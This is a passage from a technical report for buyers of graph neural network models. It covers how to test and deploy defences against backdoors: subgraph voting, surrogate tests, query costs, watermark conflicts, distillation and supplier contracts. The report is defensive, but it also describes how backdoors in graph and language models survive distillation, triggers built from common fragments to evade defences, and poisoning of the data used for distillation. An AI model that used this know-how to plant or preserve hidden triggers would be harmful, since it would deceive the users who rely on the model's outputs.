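| Data set | Smoothing: ASR and accuracy | Fine-pruning: ASR and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Above 90% when accuracy had fallen from 90% to 60% | Above 90% when accuracy was below 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | About 80% when accuracy had halved | Above 80% when accuracy was about 38% |
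| ENZYMES | About 80% when accuracy was about 35% | Above 80% when accuracy was below 35% |
| Two Reddit data sets | About 99% throughout, with accuracy almost unchanged | Above 80% when accuracy had halved |

Both defences severely degraded the model before they stopped the attack. The smoothing result on Reddit is weaker evidence than it seems, because noise that barely affects the model's normal answers is not much of a test. This smoothing also never removes a node, so all 100 copies contain the complete trigger. GraphProt's samples leave out most nodes, so the result is a poor guide to how GraphProt would perform.

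Fine-pruning did far better in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where it cut GTA's average ASR to 30% but lowered accuracy by ten points. The attacks, data and settings all differ, so the comparison doesn't show which result is typical, but it does show that a buyer can learn little about how well a defence will work from its name.

GraphProt's filter looks well suited to BadImplant, though again nobody has measured this. Both clusterings should find the trigger, a dense group of nodes with random features attached by one edge. If the filter missed it, the vote would probably fail, because a trigger this large is much harder to dilute than a two-node trigger in a graph of the same size. The standard trigger for CIFAR-10 is 20% of the average graph, which adds about 24 nodes and gives a graph of 142. With p = 0.2, each sample has 28 nodes, of which four to five on average are trigger nodes,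 and more than 95% of samples contain at least two.

### What the node-classification results add

Most newer attacks and defences are for models that classify single nodes, such as accounts in a payment network. Filters that depend on appearance have done poorly on these models, as the Pubmed results show. Retraining does better. RIGBD gave the lowest ASR against every attack in the Pubmed table, but CP-GBA still succeeded in 88% to 91% of cases across the four data sets Liu and Li tried.

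None of these results cover a defence that votes over subgraphs using only query access to a node classifier, so a buyer of such a model has no published ASR to rely on for this kind of defence. GraphProt is built for models that classify whole graphs. Adapting it to classify nodes would mean keeping the target node and some of its neighbours in every sample. If the trigger consists of direct neighbours of that node, the defence's success would depend largely on how many real neighbours the node also has.

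### A test with surrogate models

Because a buyer does not know the trigger, it cannot measure the supplied model's attack success rate (ASR). It can measure how well the defence works on surrogates, which are models it trains with backdoors it chose. The surrogates need not be good enough to replace the supplied model, and public data for a similar task may be enough to train them.

1. Set aside labelled graphs for the final test and do not use them for anything else.
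2. Train at least five clean models and five backdoored ones for each attack, with a different random start each time. Use more than one GNN design if the supplier won't say which it used.
3. Include easy attacks as well as hard ones. A reasonable set is SBA, GTA, an injected trigger, a feature-only trigger and a trigger built from real pieces of target-class graphs, each in several sizes.
4. Add an attacker who expects the vote and also trains the backdoor on small samples of triggered graphs.
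5. Choose p, K and the filter rule using some of the attacks, then fix them and test on the others.
6. Run the clean and backdoored models with and without the defence, and record the ASR, the accuracy for each class and the running time.

Tests of a defence should include simple attacks because a defence that stops a difficult attack can fail on a simple one. In image tests by Abad and colleagues, one defence let through 93.8% of attacks by BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest backdoors.

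The most useful result is the difference

$$\text{excess} = \text{ASR}_{\text{backdoored, defended}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean, defended}}$$

which is the part of the ASR that the backdoor still contributes once the defence is in place. For both terms, the buyer should count only graphs from outside the target class. It should count them whether or not the model classified them correctly beforehand, and say so in the report.

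Each ASR needs a confidence interval. If 20 of 200 triggered graphs reach the target class, the ASR is 10%, and the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of 6.6% to 14.9%. This covers only the choice of test graphs. Training the same model again can change the result too, which is why the buyer needs several models per attack. Suppose five backdoored models have defended ASRs of 8%, 9%, 12%, 15% and 16%. Their mean is 12% and their standard deviation is 3.5 points, so the 95% interval for the mean is

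$$12 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{3.5}{\sqrt{5}}$$

or about 7.6% to 16.4%. The worst of the five belongs in the report as well, because the buyer will run one supplied model and not an average.

Finally, the buyer can run the defence on the supplied model with clean graphs and compare the model's accuracy for each class with the surrogates'. If the supplied model is much less accurate on fragments than the surrogates, or predicts one class far more often, the surrogates represent it poorly and their ASRs are weak evidence about its safety.

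## Running the defence in service, and the alternatives to it

Tests on surrogates help the company choose a defence, but that defence then adds queries to every request. GraphProt's plain vote takes five queries per molecule. A certificate takes about 1,000, and the abstention rule, which withholds an answer when the vote is too close, can take as many. Yang and colleagues give no prices or running times, so the example below uses assumed ones.

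### What the queries cost

Suppose the company screens 10,000 molecules a day, pays the supplier $0.001 per query and waits 0.05 seconds for each answer.

| What the company runs | Queries per day | Cost per day | Delay per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 10,000 | $10 | 0.05 seconds |
| Five votes | 50,000 | $50 | 0.25 seconds |
| 1,000 votes | 10 million | $10,000 | 50 seconds |
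| 1,000 votes for 200 high-stakes molecules, five for the rest | 249,000 | $249 | 50 or 0.25 seconds |

The delays are calculated for queries sent one at a time. Sending 20 at once would cut a 50-second delay to 2.5 seconds, but the bill would stay the same.

Going from five votes to 1,000 adds about $1 per molecule. Suppose, as a guess, that one request in 10,000 is an attack. GraphProt-R let through about one attack in five in Yang and colleagues' tests, so about one request in 50,000 would be an attack that five votes miss. If 1,000 votes catch all of these, the extra queries are worth the money when a wrong answer would cost more than about $50,000. A wrong answer in routine screening would cost less than that, but one about a compound about to enter human trials could easily cost more.

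Abstentions can cost far more than queries. If each abstention leads to a $500 laboratory test and the company abstains on one high-stakes molecule in ten, the average cost rises from $1 to $51 and the break-even loss rises to about $2.5 million. The company can save money by skipping the extra votes when the five-vote answer is "toxic", if the only dangerous mistake is passing a toxic molecule.

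The company can also start with a smaller vote. For the 21-node molecule, 20 unanimous votes satisfy the abstention rule against five injected nodes at 97.5% confidence. If the votes are not unanimous, the company can draw 1,000 more and apply the rule again at 97.5%. The total risk of error stays within 5%, and each case settled by the first 20 votes costs two cents.

Small molecules allow a much larger saving. If the model's input records only which of ten elements each atom is and which atoms share a bond, a sample of up to four atoms can be one of only 32,670 different fragments. The company could query each fragment once, for about $33 in total, and work out every later vote from the stored answers. At p = 0.2 this covers molecules of up to 24 nodes. A supplier who hosts the model could no longer tamper with the votes for a particular molecule, because it would never see the molecule.

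This is a calculation, not a published method, and the table grows quickly if the model also uses charges or bond types. Such a table would be impractical for 14-node samples from a collaboration network. The calculation also shows how little information the vote uses, since it classifies a 24-atom molecule using only answers from those 32,670.

### Hiring a defence provider

*Defense-as-a-Service* proposes a defence provider that sits between the customers and the model. The provider sees every customer's complete graph, every answer from the model and the final result. For a drug developer, the graph itself may be secret. The arrangement mainly protects the model owner's intellectual property, and does so incompletely, although Yang and colleagues also present it as a way to preserve privacy.

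Anyone who can query a model can try to copy it. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested twelve ways of copying a GNN through queries. With a medium number of queries, the best copies agreed with the original more than 90% of the time on most of the ten node-classification data sets. A defence provider has months of queries and answers that it could use to try to copy the model.

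The provider can also return any answer it likes, so a bribed employee could pass a toxic molecule without using a backdoor. The company can check for this by requiring the provider to record the nodes in each sample and the resulting votes, then rerunning a random 1% of requests. If the provider falsified 300 answers, the company would have a 95% chance of rerunning at least one, but it would miss a single false answer 99% of the time.

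GraphProt's clustering and sampling methods are available in free software, so a business that can run an online service can probably run the defence itself. An outside specialist would be more useful for designing the surrogate tests, which don't require customers' graphs.

### Two conflicts with the supplier

Suppliers who fear that their models will be copied may watch for unusual queries. A subgraph vote produces many of these, because it sends the supplier each molecule as five or 1,000 overlapping fragments, few of which look like real molecules.

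Zhao and colleagues found that some defences against model copying also hurt ordinary users. On the citation network Cora, accuracy was 79.6% when the service returned only the top class, but 40.2% under PRADA, which checks for suspicious patterns of queries, and 41.0% under a defence that gives misleading answers to queries it flags as suspicious. The misleading answers lowered accuracy on all ten data sets. These tests used node classifiers and did not include queries from a subgraph vote, but the fragments such a vote sends are likely to look more suspicious than ordinary queries.

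The company will notice if the supplier blocks its queries. False answers are more dangerous because they go straight into the vote. The contract should therefore allow a stated number of unusual queries and forbid the supplier to alter answers. The company can ask for these terms without describing the vote, so that a dishonest supplier gets no warning. It can also resend a few old queries each day to check whether the answers have changed.

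Watermarks cause a different conflict. *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks based on Backdoor Attacks* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to return a chosen class for graphs that contain a secret subgraph. To check whether a service runs a copy of the model, the owner sends the service such graphs and counts how often it returns the chosen class. In one test on the NCI1 molecules, clean models returned that class at most 15% of the time and watermarked models at least 89% of the time. The owner claims the model if the rate exceeds 53.5%.

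A defence that suppresses triggers can make this check fail. GraphProt-T cut the success rate of the subgraph backdoor attack on NCI1 to 10.7%, and the watermark uses much the same kind of trigger. If the defence suppressed the watermark too, the owner would conclude that the service was running someone else's model. A licensed buyer has no reason to hide the model's origin, but its contract may forbid interfering with the watermark. The buyer could give the supplier a separate, private way to query the undefended model. Newer watermark designs may not remove the conflict. *WGLE* (2025) describes its watermark as backdoor-free, but the owner still checks it with a specially generated graph.

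Xu and colleagues tried to remove their own watermark with a vote almost identical to GraphProt-R, which keeps a random share of the nodes in each sample. The vote weakened the watermark, but in most cases accuracy on whole-graph tasks fell well below a clean model's, which they judged unacceptable. Yang and colleagues reported that GraphProt-R lost less than four points of accuracy on NCI1 and COLLAB, two of the data sets Xu and colleagues used.

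Part of the reason may be that Xu and colleagues had more accurate models. Their clean GraphSAGE model scored 75% on NCI1 and 80% on COLLAB, against 64% and 68% in Yang and colleagues' GTA tests. A more accurate model may rely more on the structure that sampling destroys. If so, buyers of accurate models would probably lose more accuracy than GraphProt's published results suggest.

### What to log and when to involve a person

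A sixth query, on the whole graph, lets the company compare the model's plain answer with the vote. A trigger should affect the plain answer more, so a disagreement between the two is useful evidence. If the attacker wants "not toxic", the company could use these rules:

| Plain answer | Five-vote result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | Not toxic, by 5–0 or 4–1 | Return "not toxic" |
| Not toxic | Not toxic, by 3–2 | Send to a person |
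| Not toxic | Toxic | Send to a person as a possible attack |
| Toxic | Not toxic | Return "toxic" or order a laboratory test |
| Toxic | Toxic | Return "toxic" |

In the fourth case, the samples may have missed the toxic part of the molecule, so the vote should not override the plain answer.

If the backdoor needs two trigger nodes, sending 3–2 results to a person cuts the attacker's chance of getting the 21-node molecule through from 8% to about 1%. If one trigger node is enough, the chance falls only from 83% to 52%.

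Most of the cases sent for review will be clean. In the GTA test on AIDS molecules, the backdoored GCN classified 91.7% of clean graphs correctly and GraphProt-T classified 90.5% correctly. With two classes, the two answers differ only when exactly one of them is wrong, so they differed on between 1.2% and 17.8% of the graphs. For 10,000 molecules a day, that is 120 to 1,780 disagreements, counting both directions. The company should measure its own disagreement rate before it promises customers a review time.

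For each request, the company should log the graph, the customer's account, the model version, the nodes the filter deleted, the sampled nodes, every vote and both answers. If someone later discloses the trigger, the company can search these records for past attacks. It can also look for accounts that send many disputed graphs. The company should reuse the stored answer when the same graph comes back, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. If customers require the company to delete their graphs, it cannot check them later.

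### More access, or a second model

If the vote costs too much accuracy, the company can ask the supplier for the model's weights. With those and a few dozen clean graphs, it could repair the model directly. The method in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025), for example, uses the outputs of the model's intermediate layers. It still worked when the trigger grew from 5% to 50% of the original graph, whereas GraphProt's results got much worse near the top of that range. A supplier who won't release the weights might let an independent auditor make the repair under a confidentiality agreement.

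The company could instead buy a second model from another supplier and pass a molecule only if both models return "not toxic". An attack on the backdoored model then succeeds only if its trigger also works on the other one. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GTA succeeded about as often on clean models as it did against GraphProt-T, on average, and the other two attacks succeeded roughly half as often. On these figures, a second model would protect at least as well as the vote, using two queries instead of five and without classifying fragments. It could also stop feature triggers that cover the whole graph, which a subgraph vote cannot dilute.

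This estimate is based on published averages and depends on the models being independent. Two suppliers may have trained on the same poisoned public data or started from the same backdoored encoder. The company should ask both suppliers where their data and starting weights came from.

Disagreements between clean answers are a drawback here too. If both models are about 92% accurate and make unrelated errors, they disagree on about 15% of molecules. The actual rate is probably lower because models tend to get the same difficult molecules wrong. A third independent model could settle many of these disagreements.

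### Training a new model on the supplied model's answers

In distillation, the company trains a new model, called the student, to reproduce the supplied model's answers on clean molecules. At the assumed price, 10,000 answers would cost $10, and the company could inspect the student. Because distillation is also a way to steal models, the company would need the supplier's permission.

Distillation might remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) proposed it as a defence for image models, on the grounds that clean images do not evoke the trigger's behaviour, so a student model that is never exposed to it should have nothing to copy. Tests on graphs and language models show that the student sometimes copies the backdoor anyway.

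In the most relevant test, by Xu and colleagues, the backdoor survived distillation. They distilled their watermarked graph classifiers into students of the same design, using half of the ordinary test graphs. A student's response to the watermark was at most five percentage points weaker than the original model's. For one model on NCI1, it fell from 96% to 93%.

By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that the same type of watermark, tested under its original set-up, lost some of its signal in the copy. Results from their wider tests, on node classifiers, varied a great deal. On a network of products sold together, the response fell from 100% to 59%, while on another data set it stayed below 6% in every copy. Three other watermarks fell to 15% or less on the product network. A buyer therefore cannot assume that distillation will or will not remove a backdoor from a graph model.

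In language models, whether a backdoor survives distillation may depend on what the student is trained on. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained models to refuse requests that contained a trigger, then distilled them on data with no examples of the backdoor. Students trained only on text from the backdoored models refused 1.7% of triggered requests, slightly less than untouched models did. Students trained on the backdoored models' scores for each possible next word refused 20% on average and 85.5% in the worst case. Most of these results come from a single training run.

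For a graph classifier, the predicted class is the nearest equivalent to produced text, and the list of probabilities is the nearest equivalent to the scores. If the pattern carries over, a company that distils should use the predicted classes (hard labels) even if the supplier offers probabilities. This is an inference from a different kind of model, but following it has little downside.

Attackers can also design backdoors to survive distillation. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that standard language-model backdoors mostly failed to transfer to the student, with success rates below 6%. They then built a trigger from individually common words, which also appear in ordinary text, and that backdoor could survive. An attacker could try the same with a graph trigger made of common molecular fragments. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to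 Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes another attack, by Ge and colleagues, in which the attacker trains a stand-in for the student and adjusts the trigger until the backdoor transfers.

The molecules the company sends also need checking. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, poisoned the images used for distillation and so planted a backdoor in a student model whose teacher was clean.

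The company can test the whole process by distilling surrogates with known backdoors and measuring how often the triggers work on the students. It should start each student from random weights and try a different GNN design from the supplier's. If the results are mixed, the company can still run the student alongside the supplied model as a check. The student would be a less independent check than a model from another supplier, because it learns the supplied model's ordinary mistakes and perhaps its backdoor.

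### What a buyer can demand

The US standards agency NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. It covers both backdoors planted through training data and models that a supplier has poisoned. The taxonomy is voluntary and gives a buyer no rights, but a buyer can use its definitions in a contract that requires the supplier to disclose how it tested for these attacks.

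The EU AI Act is binding, but its relevant duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attacks, including poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. Article 25 requires the company that provides the system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The provider could cite this duty when requesting weights or test results, although the Act's preamble says suppliers need not compromise their trade secrets. Suppliers who publish a component under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the duty to make an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The duty would therefore not cover many models downloaded from public repositories.

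These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Even then, many buyers of graph models may not benefit. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but leaves out financial fraud detection, and the Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research. A company that screens molecules or transactions may therefore have only the rights in its contract. It should get written permission to query the model with fragments in bulk and to train a student model, because a supplier's standard terms may forbid both.
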